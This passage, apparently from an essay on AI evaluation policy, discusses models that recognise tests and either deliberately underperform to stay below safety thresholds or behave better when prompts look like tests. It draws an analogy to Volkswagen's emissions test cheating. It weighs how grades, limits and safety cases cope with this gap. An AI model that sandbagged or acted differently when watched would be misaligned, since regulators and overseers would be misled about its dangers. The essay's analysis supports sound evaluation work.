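A model that recognizes it is being tested could also get a lower capability score. Brundage and colleagues warn of models that deliberately underperform to avoid crossing a safety threshold. A regulator who relied on such a score would think the model less dangerous than it is.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. European regulators have since added tests on the road. AI testers could similarly measure how a model handles ordinary work, with the customers' permission, though serious failures may be too rare in that work to measure.

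Developers could also report how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 contains little on the size or direction of this effect. Evaluation rules could require developers to run part of each behavioural test twice, once with a line like peralice's, and to publish both results. A large gap would be a reason not to rely on the main figure, but a small one would give only limited reassurance, because a model that already suspects a test may not react to being told.

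### Do grades and limits avoid these problems?

Supporters of publishing figures alone can reply that none of this favours an overall grade or a limit, because both depend on the same test results. In the invented example for AILuminate, a chatbot with fewer than 1% violating answers earned a grade of Very Good. If 0.9% of its answers are violating in tests but 1.8% are in use, its grade is wrong, and a regulator with a limit of 1% would wrongly approve it.

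Combining results into a score doesn't remove the error either. Averaging partly cancels mistakes that raise some results and lower others. But if a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a test, most of its safety results will be too good, and so will their average. Separate figures at least let a reader set aside the doubtful results and keep the rest, which a single score doesn't allow.

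The reply is weaker against a safety case, which can include evidence that doesn't come from testing the model. For example, a hospital employee who checks outgoing messages may catch a leaked medical record whether or not the model behaved well in its tests. Auditors with deep access could add what they learned from incident reports and staff interviews.
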